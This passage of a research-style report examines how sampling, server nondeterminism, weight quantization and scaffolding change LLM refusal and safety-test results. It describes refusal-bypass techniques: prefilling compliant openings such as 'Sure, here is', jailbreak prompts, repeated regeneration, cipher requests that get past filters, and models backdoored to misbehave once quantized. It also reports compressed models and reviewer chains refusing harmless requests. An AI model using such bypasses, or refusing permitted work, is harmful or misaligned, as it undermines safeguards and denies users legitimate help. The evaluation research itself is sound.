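Howard and colleagues sampled at temperatures up to 2, with truncation to keep the text coherent. They tested seven models on 2,650 prompts, about half of them harmless, with ten seeds at each temperature. When a model refused a prompt under greedy decoding, its replies at temperature 2 were still refusals 91.9% of the time on average. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38.2% of these prompts produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. These figures don't show how much the overall refusal rate changed, because they leave out prompts that a model answers under greedy decoding but may refuse under sampling.

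Howard and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the software first generates a few tokens greedily. If they match a known refusal opening, it completes and returns that refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples a reply as usual. At temperature 2, this preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals and slowed the median non-refusal by only 2 to 4%. With this method, the results of a greedy refusal test apply much better to a high-temperature service.

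### Telling noise from a shift

Two runs can produce different labels on many prompts but the same overall rate of bad replies. Suppose prompt i gets a bad reply with probability qᵢ in one configuration and rᵢ in another, and testers collect one reply from each. The expected paired shift is the average of rᵢ − qᵢ. The expected churn, the share of prompts whose label differs, is the average of qᵢ(1 − rᵢ) + rᵢ(1 − qᵢ). If the two configurations are identical, the expected shift is zero, but the churn is zero only if every prompt always gets the same label. If a fifth of the prompts have a 50% chance of a bad reply and the rest always get the same label, two runs of the same system will produce different labels on about 10% of prompts.

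Kaya measured this baseline for two small chat models. Two sampled runs with the same, unrounded weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for one model and 18.9% for the other. Disagreement is probably lower in ordinary use, because Kaya supplied the first tokens of a compliant reply, which left many prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying.

To detect a real shift, testers can compare the number of labels that changed from safe to dangerous with the number that changed the other way. If 100 of 1,000 labels change through noise alone, the split will usually be between 40–60 and 60–40. A 70–30 split would be strong evidence of a real shift, in this case a change of four percentage points in the share of labels that are dangerous. McNemar's test makes this comparison exact.

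Larsen's warning about single-shot tests, which collect one reply per prompt, applies more to results for individual prompts than to average rates. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single reply had the same label as the majority of five on 90.3% of prompts, and this overstates the reliability of a single reply because that reply was one of the five. A single-shot test therefore gives an unreliable list of the prompts that a model mishandles, but it still gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate at that temperature. Testers with a fixed budget usually improve this estimate more by adding prompts than by repeating old ones.

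Evaluators need to run a prompt repeatedly to find out whether it can ever cause a failure. Across the four models in Larsen's study, there were 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, and in 454 of them the model fully complied at least once in 20 replies. A user who can press "regenerate" may reach those failures even if the average failure rate is low.

### Why the same settings give different text

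Greedy decoding (temperature 0) can produce different replies to the same prompt, even though the software makes no random choices and the seed shouldn't matter. Larsen compared five temperature-0 replies to each prompt and found that all five were identical for only 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluation setups, AI judges and regression tests all rely on greedy decoding being reproducible.

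The differences come from rounding. As in the verified image classifiers, the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why that order varies. A server processes requests from several customers together, as a batch, to make full use of its graphics chips. The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may divide sums differently depending on the size of the batch. When there are many requests, one core of the chip can add up all the numbers for one request. When there are few, the kernel may split each sum across several cores that would otherwise be idle, then combine the partial sums. The same request can therefore get slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

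According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. But customers can't control who else is using the service, so from their side the answers vary unpredictably. A common explanation for this variation had been that the processor's cores finish in a random order, but the lab says the kernels that generate text don't depend on that order.

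Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. A forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies with standard kernels and only one with the new kernels. The new kernels are slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a program for serving language models.

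A rounding difference changes a token only if it is large enough to change the sampler's choice (*LLM-42*, 2026). Under greedy decoding, this happens when the top two tokens are almost tied. Once one token differs, the rest of the reply continues from different text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, 2026) compares two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a wider range but is coarser. The next number after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16. With the same hardware, model and prompt, switching formats changed the greedy output for 49 to 100% of prompts across six models and three benchmarks. Storing numbers in 32 bits almost eliminates the problem. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy results at that precision barely varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size.

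A change in the text of a model's answers does not necessarily change their average quality. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, had a small reasoning model answer each question in a mathematics competition 32 times. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the model scored 22.6% in BF16, 20.1% in FP16 and 22.3% in 32-bit arithmetic. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it scored highest in FP16 and lowest in 32-bit arithmetic.

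### Batch size and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether batching affects refusals in particular. The first experiment used greedy decoding on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights and compared each prompt's label across batch sizes from 1 to 32. Labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts and 0.14% on knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that batching changed refusals more readily than other answers.

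Further checks did not support this impression. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 genuine. In the others, the automatic scoring was wrong, for example because it misclassified a reworded refusal. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, based on one person's judgement. When Kadadekar extended the experiment to 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as other labels. The rate varied by model from 0 to 2.39%, and the models whose text changed most under batching also had the most changes in safety labels. Many of these label changes may not be genuine either, because the extension also relied on automatic scoring.

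Across the 15 models, 159 of the changes were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. That is a net shift of 78 towards refusal among 127,224 records, so the effect on the average is tiny. Another experiment varied which other requests shared the batch and found no overall effect, though it could only have detected one of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe replies. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so neither the lack of an overall effect nor the direction of the rare changes is settled.

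The most direct evidence about the cause comes from rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first experiment. In the rerun, 22 labels changed again with the standard kernels, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels. The order of additions was therefore clearly responsible on that system.

Larsen's 7.8% at temperature 0 is hard to compare with Kadadekar's much lower rates because Larsen counted any disagreement among five replies, used three labels instead of a simpler score, and relied on a judge that sometimes contradicted itself. Kadadekar's results suggest that, for a small model served with greedy decoding, a refusal rate measured at one batch size will usually hold at others. Neither Kadadekar nor Larsen tested very large models.

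### Two engines in reinforcement learning

Small numerical differences can do more damage during training. In reinforcement learning, developers usually run two programs with the same weights. A fast engine generates the model's attempts, and a separate trainer computes how to adjust the weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the mismatch at a token as the difference between the log probabilities the two programs assign to it, given the same weights and preceding text.

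The method assumes that the attempts come from the trainer's distribution, π, but they come from the engine's, μ, which biases the updates. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each attempt y by π(y)/μ(y), so that attempts the engine produces too often count for less. For a long attempt, this ratio is the product of many token ratios and can become extreme. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio at a constant, and masked importance sampling ignores attempts whose ratio exceeds a limit.

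Qi and colleagues compared these corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20 and 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, a standard method without correction peaked at 73% accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Truncating the ratio token by token only delayed the collapse. Masking whole attempts kept training stable but slow, and accuracy reached 95%. With FP16 in both programs, even a simple method reached 99%, and the mismatch over whole replies was about 24 times smaller than in BF16.

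The corrections also leave what Qi and colleagues call a "deployment gap". The corrected updates are right for the trainer's distribution, but the resulting weights may not be the best ones for the serving engine that answers customers. On a separate competition test, the best corrected BF16 model scored 34% and the FP16 model scored 39%. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to this gap, though slower learning under the correction could explain part of it.

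Researchers disagree about whether precision is the root of the problem. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the problem as one of optimization, reports that importance sampling sometimes only postpones a collapse, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists further fixes, including kernels that give identical results in the engine and the trainer. Another fix applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, so the software records the engine's choices and repeats them in the trainer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the mismatch from the change in the weights since the engine generated the attempt, because both affect the ratio and standard methods already limit the effect of the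 changing weights.

A mismatch during training doesn't by itself invalidate a later safety test, because testers usually generate replies with a serving engine, as operators do. They would miss the engine's effect only if they scored the model inside the training program, or if the operator later switched to different serving software. The experiments by Qi and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy, so they don't show how much such a switch would affect refusals.

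## Does a compressed copy keep the original's safety behaviour?

The rounding in a server's arithmetic is tiny and rarely changes whether a model refuses a request. Juniper's infrastructure team rounded much more coarsely when it reduced the model's weights to four bits after the safety test. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. At four bits it needs little more than 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

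### A rounding example

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a group of weights by a shared scale, rounds each result to a whole number, and stores the whole numbers and the scale. Suppose a group contains the four weights below and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, a range that fits in four bits. The scale is the largest weight divided by 7, or 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Weight in the copy | Error |
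|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

With eight bits, the whole numbers could run from −127 to 127, and no error would exceed 0.003. One large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole group. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero. Engineers therefore use small groups, often of 64 weights. Each group needs its own scale and often an offset, at 16 bits each, so a "4-bit" copy with both stores 4 + 32/64 = 4.5 bits per weight.

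| Format | Method |
|---|---|
| 8-bit (INT8, FP8, Q8_0) | Usually round-to-nearest, with up to 256 levels |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | As in the example, with up to 16 levels |
| AWQ | Sample text shows which inputs matter most, and the software rescales their weights before rounding so that they lose less |
| GPTQ | The software rounds weights in sequence and uses sample text to adjust the remaining ones, so that errors partly cancel |
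| GGUF | A file format for the program llama.cpp, with versions from about eight bits to below two, such as Q4_K_M, that keep some parts of the model more precise than others |

Bit-width labels on compressed copies are only approximate. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured two GGUF copies labelled "3-bit" and found that they stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight.

Compression brings large savings for models of any size. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, a 4-bit copy of its Beam model takes up 274 gibibytes instead of 934, and each chip produces about six times as much text at the same speed for each user.

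Different hardware needs different formats, so some developers make several compressed copies of their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, describes a family of open models with versions for NVIDIA chips, Apple computers and llama.cpp. For other models, outsiders make the copies, because the simpler conversions need no training and take a single command. Kaya notes that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once someone rounds its weights.

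Engineers can also compress a model by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or by distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *UniComp* (2026) compared these methods with quantization and warns that compressed models can pass performance benchmarks while their safety, privacy or fairness degrades unpredictably. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026), pruning 20% of the weights hardly affected the safety of one small Gemma model but quickly damaged the safety of other small models.

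### Quality holds while refusals fall

A team that compresses a model might skip the safety tests if the copy still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on six models with up to about 7 billion weights, covering 51 combinations of model and format, including the baselines. Kadadekar measured quality by how coherent the answers were and how closely they matched reference texts, and safety mainly by how often the model refused harmful requests.

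In ten of the copies, quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies. Six of the ten are shown here.

| Model | Format | Change in one quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
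| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The AWQ and GPTQ copies of another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, had lower quality and refused less often, so a quality check would have caught them. GGUF copies at four bits or more did much better, with refusal rates changing by at most 2.7 points, based on a judge model's labels.

Kadadekar also looked for a general relationship between quality and safety, using 36 pairs of measures. Every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. Each correlation rests on only a few compressed copies, but this inconsistency is a good reason not to infer a copy's safety from its quality.

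The size of the losses is less certain than the pattern. The judge model found that refusal rates changed by at most 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, less than the largest losses in the table. For one copy of Mistral 7B, the judge and a search for refusal phrases gave refusal rates 65 points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items and confirmed all ten cases, but no human checked the labels. The tests used single requests in English, and Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 billion weights or more without repeating the study on them.

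Kadadekar found no quick internal measurement that could identify the ten copies. Changes in the wording of their refusals, which had become longer and less uniform, were a better clue. A score based on these changes flagged all ten and rated 23 of the 45 compressed copies as low risk. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same copies, so another team would have to recalibrate it before using it.

### Changed labels without a changed rate

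A fall of 50 points is hard to mistake for noise, but smaller changes are easily confused with churn, where individual decisions flip in both directions and largely cancel out. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports an example from reward models, which score answers during training. In one 4-bit copy, 3.99% of the decisions about which of two answers was better flipped, but accuracy changed by only 0.03 points because almost as many flips corrected errors as introduced them.

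Kaya therefore began by measuring how much an almost harmless change alters a model's replies, using 8-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). For the two models checked, rerunning the original reproduced every reply exactly. The 8-bit copies worded most replies differently, and the judged label changed for 3 to 10% of prompts. However, the rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, which is within noise.

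At four bits, roughly twice as many labels changed. On one test, 104 of the 562 labels changed for Llama, 52 in each direction, so the net shift was zero.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya preregistered the hypotheses and decision rules for the main tests before collecting the data for those tests. Kaya kept the plan in a private repository with dated entries, so outsiders have to request the history to check it.

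The study used two settings. In the "forced start", the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. This tests how easily someone can bypass the model's refusals. In the "free start", it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

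| Model | Shift in harmful replies, forced start (points) | Shift in compliance, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 |

Only two changes, +6.2 and −10.3 percentage points, were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With a forced start, harmful continuations from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. With a free start, Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. In that test, 54 prompts that had worked on the original failed on the 4-bit copy, and 13 that had failed on the original worked on the copy. The 8-bit copy of Llama showed no significant change.

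The 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while its refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. Kaya concludes that the model had become more reluctant to answer anything that looked like a jailbreak, but no better at recognising harm. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

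### Flipping, shuffling and scaling the error

Rounding to four bits moves billions of weights slightly. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would have made Llama more reluctant and Qwen2.5-3B easier to push. To find out, Kaya computed the rounding error E, the difference between each rounded weight and the original W, and built 16-bit models with altered versions of this error:

- a "mirror" model, W − E, in which every error has the opposite sign
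- three models in which the errors are shuffled among the weights of each group
- three models with random noise of the same overall size as the error
- models with half and twice the error, W + ½E and W + 2E

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error in a 16-bit model | +4.8 | −10.7 |
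| Mirror | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three models | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three models | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random versions produced an average shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither clearly different from zero. If only the size of the error mattered, they would have shifted each model about as much as the real copy did, and in the same direction.

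A simple approximation helps to explain this. If a behaviour responds smoothly to small changes in the weights, its rate in a model with weights W + aE is roughly

rate(W) + a · Σ gᵢEᵢ

where gᵢ is the rate's sensitivity to weight i and Eᵢ is the error in that weight. The sum depends on which weights receive which errors. Reversing all the errors reverses its sign, and doubling them doubles it. Shuffling them pairs each error with a different sensitivity, so the products tend to cancel. Kaya's results fit this fairly well, with shifts that grew almost in proportion to a.

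The fit isn't perfect. Neither mirror model differed significantly from its original, although both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copies. For Llama, the three shuffled models averaged about half of the real shift, so part of that shift may come from something that shuffling preserves, such as the size of the errors in each group. One model with random noise also complied 6.5 points more often. The effects of random disturbances average out over many copies, but the compliance rate of a single copy can still change by several points.

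Other formats, which produce different rounding errors, gave different results on the same models. AWQ reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ made Llama comply 5.2 points less often, and the GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B was too damaged to use. The GGUF format Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model, and Kadadekar also found small changes with this format. Q4_K_M's extra bits don't explain its result on Qwen2.5-3B, because a round-to-nearest copy with the same 5.0 bits per weight did shift.

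A team therefore can't predict from the number of bits whether a copy will still refuse the same requests. Likelihood on reference text doesn't reliably predict this either, as Llama's half-error model showed. Kaya also tested an internal signal associated with refusal. It moved in the expected direction in both copies whose behaviour had shifted, but about as much in some copies whose behaviour stayed the same. Kaya recommends using eight bits where memory allows, and otherwise comparing each copy with its original. For Juniper, that would mean sending the same questions to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions.

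### Deception and bias in written answers

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on several safety behaviours other than refusal, with 300 prompts for each. After 4-bit rounding, the model complied with deceptive requests in 53.7% of cases, up from 42.7%. Its compliance with harmful requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, while its score for following explicit instructions fell by only one point. On multiple-choice tests, safety-related scores didn't fall clearly more than general ones.

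The experimenters used one seed and reported no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats the two samples as independent suggests that, with 300 prompts, noise alone could produce differences of about 8 points on the deception test and 6 on the harmful requests. The rise in deception is therefore probably real, but the rise in harmful compliance could be due to chance. AWQ lowered harmful compliance by 3.7 points.

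The smaller Qwen3-1.7B seemed to do much worse, with harmful compliance rising from 56.7% to 77.6% at four bits. The judge may have counted some gibberish as compliance, though, because 42% of the model's replies at four bits were highly repetitive, compared with 3% before compression. Most of this breakdown did not show up in multiple-choice tests, where the model only ranks given answers and so cannot start repeating itself.

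In a Tech Policy Press article in August 2026, Ferrara argued that short safety checks miss harm in long replies. Compressed models passed the usual tests but volunteered stereotypes in 24 to 27% of their open-ended answers. The share stayed in that range at every level of compression examined, so the figures are better evidence of bias in the models than of any effect of compression. Ferrara calls the link between more compression and more bias "the less certain claim".

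For one test in a research paper, Ferrara asked a Qwen model with 27 billion weights and a Gemma model with 31 billion to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma in 63.4%. These rates fell by no more than 1.1 percentage points in copies with at least 4.0 bits per weight, but by 25 to 54 points in copies with 2.8 bits or fewer.

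Qwen's two most compressed copies often just repeated the opening instead of rebutting the stereotype. A 1-bit model that another company had trained from Qwen endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, up from 7.7%, while still refusing 98.8% of directly harmful requests. It would have passed a release test that counted only refusals. Ferrara tested no copies between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so it is unclear where the decline begins.

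### Why audits disagree

Kaya's results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model, since the same method had opposite effects on two models of similar size. Size may also matter. *MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantization raised the success rate of harmful requests by 3.0 to 4.4 points in a model with 7 billion weights and slightly lowered it in one with 13 billion, but two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

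The compression format matters just as much. In Kadadekar's study, Q4_K_M copies showed little change, but several refusal rates fell sharply in GPTQ copies of the same models. An audit of only the Q4_K_M copies would have missed those drops. Kaya reports that *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), an earlier audit of 66 compressed copies, found no method that was consistently the safest.

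A shift in safety behaviour can show up with some test prompts and not with others. When Kaya began the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", Llama's ten-point drop disappeared. The audit of 66 copies used two sets of safety prompts, and one showed the differences between compression methods much more clearly than the other.

The size of the measured change also depends on who or what judges the replies. Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start shift was +6.2 points using the judge model's labels, +11.0 using a second model's, and +19.4 using Kaya's own, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for Kaya's figure. Much of the disagreement concerned replies cut off at 128 tokens. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, whereas the judge model tended to count it only once the harmful content itself appeared. In Ferrara's study, endorsements in the most compressed Gemma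 copy rose by 17 points according to one judge and 5 according to the other.

A comparison can also mix compression with another change. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 42.4% of harmful requests in a test that varied the decoding settings to weaken refusals. The original model complied with 25.1% under the same settings, and its baseline rate was 0.3%. Compression therefore accounts for about 17 points of the difference between 0.3% and 42.4%, and the decoding settings account for the rest.

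### What a repair restores

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to bring a compressed copy's refusals back to the original's level. The method has three steps:

1. Both models answer the same prompts, and the software labels the original's answer as preferred and the copy's answer as rejected.
2. The software estimates how important each of the copy's weights is for safety, from the size of the weight and how strongly the loss responds to it.
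3. It trains the copy to favour the preferred answers, changing only the most important weights and rounding the changes to the copy's format.

The team tested this repair on 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For one copy, made with a method that combines rounding and fine-tuning, it lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 42.3% to 2.4%, close to the original's 0.3%. Training all the weights the same way worked equally well but took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2. By default, Q-resafe treats 60% of the weights as important, so the repair is not very selective. In a related test, changing only the top 20% left the compliance rate at 13.9%.

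For AWQ, the team used a simpler version without training, which keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the others. This lowered the 42.4% rate to 25.0%, almost exactly the original's rate under those decoding settings, but made the file larger. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) also protects selected weights, and *Q-realign* (2026) combines the repair with quantization.

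Repair worked less well on copies that were less safe to begin with. A 2-bit copy still complied with 12.4% of harmful requests after repair. Some compression methods fine-tune the model on example conversations, so bad examples can also make the copy less safe. When ten openly harmful examples replaced harmless ones, the fine-tuned Llama copy's compliance rate doubled to 85.3%. When the examples used role-play to make the model obedient, the Llama copy's rate was still 13.3 percentage points above the original's after repair with Q-resafe.

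Chen and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests and general usefulness. They didn't test whether the repaired copies still corrected stereotypes or whether they refused too many harmless requests, which would be the main concern for a copy like Kaya's 4-bit Llama. A team therefore has to compare the repaired copy with the original on every behaviour it cares about.

### Large models and closed services

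The best evidence on a very large model comes from Reflection's own tests of Beam, which has 501 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them per token.

| Copy of Beam | Refused or redirected harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| 8-bit | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| 4-bit | 88.5% | 82.1% |

These differences are small. Reflection rounded only part of the model to four bits and chose the rounding using sample text mostly from software-engineering sessions, so the result doesn't depend on safety examples in that text. On similar text, the 4-bit copy diverged from the original by 0.029 nats per token. At that rate, a 500-token reply would diverge by 14.5 nats, which is far too much for a divergence bound to be useful, but the refusal rate changed by only 0.4 percentage points.

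But the figures are averages over all categories of harm, so opposite shifts in different categories could cancel out, and they don't include confidence intervals or churn. They also cover only one model and the recipes its developer chose. Ferrara also found stable results at four bits and above, in models of around 30 billion weights. No comparable public experiment covers the strongest closed models, and it's unclear whether their safety behaviour is more robust because of their size or more fragile because it involves finer judgements.

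Operators can compress more than a model's weights. Beam's 8-bit copy stores the model's working memory of the conversation in eight bits as well. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion weights, the developers also rounded the activations to four bits to speed up computation, which lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.74 points. *K2-Horizon* compares its compressed copies with the originals on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Kadadekar's results suggest that such scores predict refusals poorly.

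Customers of a closed service usually don't know how many bits the provider uses to store each weight, or whether it switches to a more compressed copy when demand is high. Even if they noticed a change in refusals, they couldn't easily attribute it to compression, because only the provider can send the same prompts to both the original and the compressed copy.

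## What happens when safeguards, prompts or tools around the model change?

Juniper's new system prompt, helpline classifier and scaffold changed only what surrounds the model, whereas compression alters the model itself. If the complete assistant gives few dangerous answers, the reason may be the model, a component around it, or the way the two work together. The chain needs to know which before it changes the model or any component.

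### A model and a filter

Suppose a model produces a harmful reply on 5% of attempts by attackers. A filter checks every reply, but on 10% of attempts it would miss a harmful one. A harmful reply reaches the user only if the model and the filter fail on the same attempt.

| Situation | Harmful replies that reach the user |
|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 0.5% |
| The filter misses every harmful reply that this model produces | 5% |
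| The filter misses none of them | 0% |
| The operator removes the filter | 5% |

It is risky to assume that safeguards fail independently when people are attacking the system. A request written in a cipher might get past both the model's refusals and a filter trained on ordinary text, and attackers can keep rewording a request until both fail.

Users receive harmful replies at a rate of h × m, where h is the model's rate of harmful replies and m is the share of those replies that the filter misses. Because m depends on the model, an update that lowers h can still expose users to more harmful replies. For example, if an update lowers h from 5% to 2% but raises m from 10% to 50%, the rate for users rises from 0.5% to 1%.

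Testers can measure the overlap by recording, for each attempt, whether the model's reply was harmful and whether the filter let it through. In 2,000 attempts, this model would produce about 100 harmful replies, and about 10 of them would get through if the filter's errors were independent of the model's. If 60 get through, the system's rate is 3%. Testers can also calculate from the same records that the rate would be 5% without the filter.

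### Four ways to run the same six models

A scaffold can change the question that reaches the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six leading models the same test items in four configurations:

- **Direct:** the model answers in a single API call.
- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator and a scratchpad, for up to five rounds.
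- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the results.

The 2,617 items came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sound harmful. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

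Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. ReAct and the critic were within two percentage points of direct answering, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating configurations as equivalent. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions than direct answering.

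| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
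| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

The ranking changed too. Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, Llama 4 had the lowest score when called directly and the second-highest under map-reduce. On sycophancy, Opus 4.6 dropped from first place to third, as its share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%. Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items. The average over the five models moved by only 0.4 points, so an operator could have learned almost nothing about either model from it.

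A higher benchmark score can also hide a loss in safety. Scores on the refusal benchmark rose by 8.4 points under map-reduce, partly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusal rate for unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

### Did the models become less safe?

Much of the loss under map-reduce came from how the scaffold passed on the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the model split a question into parts, it usually left the answer options out of the calls that worked on those parts, although the final call included them. Gringras reran 200 items with the options restored to every call. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for three other models, and none for Llama 4.

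Question format affects scores even when no scaffold splits the questions up. In a separate comparison, 33.7% of answers were non-sycophantic with multiple-choice questions and 53.3% with open-ended versions of the same questions. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice format and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, which may explain part of the gap.

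On 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a widely used toolkit, lowered it by only 4, and in that version every call includes the original question. Two scaffolds with the same name can therefore have very different effects, and Gringras's result doesn't show that splitting up tasks is generally unsafe. But a company that runs Gringras's scaffold on such questions will get the worse answers whatever the cause.

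The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of calls. Gringras compared direct answers with three chains of four calls each, whose instructions to look for bias varied in strength. The chain with the mildest instructions changed accuracy on bias questions by less than four points. The chain with the strongest instructions lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. The models more often said that a passage didn't contain the answer when it did. An operator who adds a reviewer to reduce bias may get an assistant that avoids legitimate questions.

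These scaffolds were simple, with no web search or access to outside documents, so ReAct's small average effect may not hold for agents with more powerful tools. Opus 4.6 also helped to write the testing software, which could have favoured it. With Opus excluded from the results, the loss under map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each model in each configuration, and the fact that two models moved in opposite directions on the same questions strongly supports this.

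### One model, several routes

Developers also put different components around the same model for different groups of users.

| Route | Typical surroundings |
|---|---|
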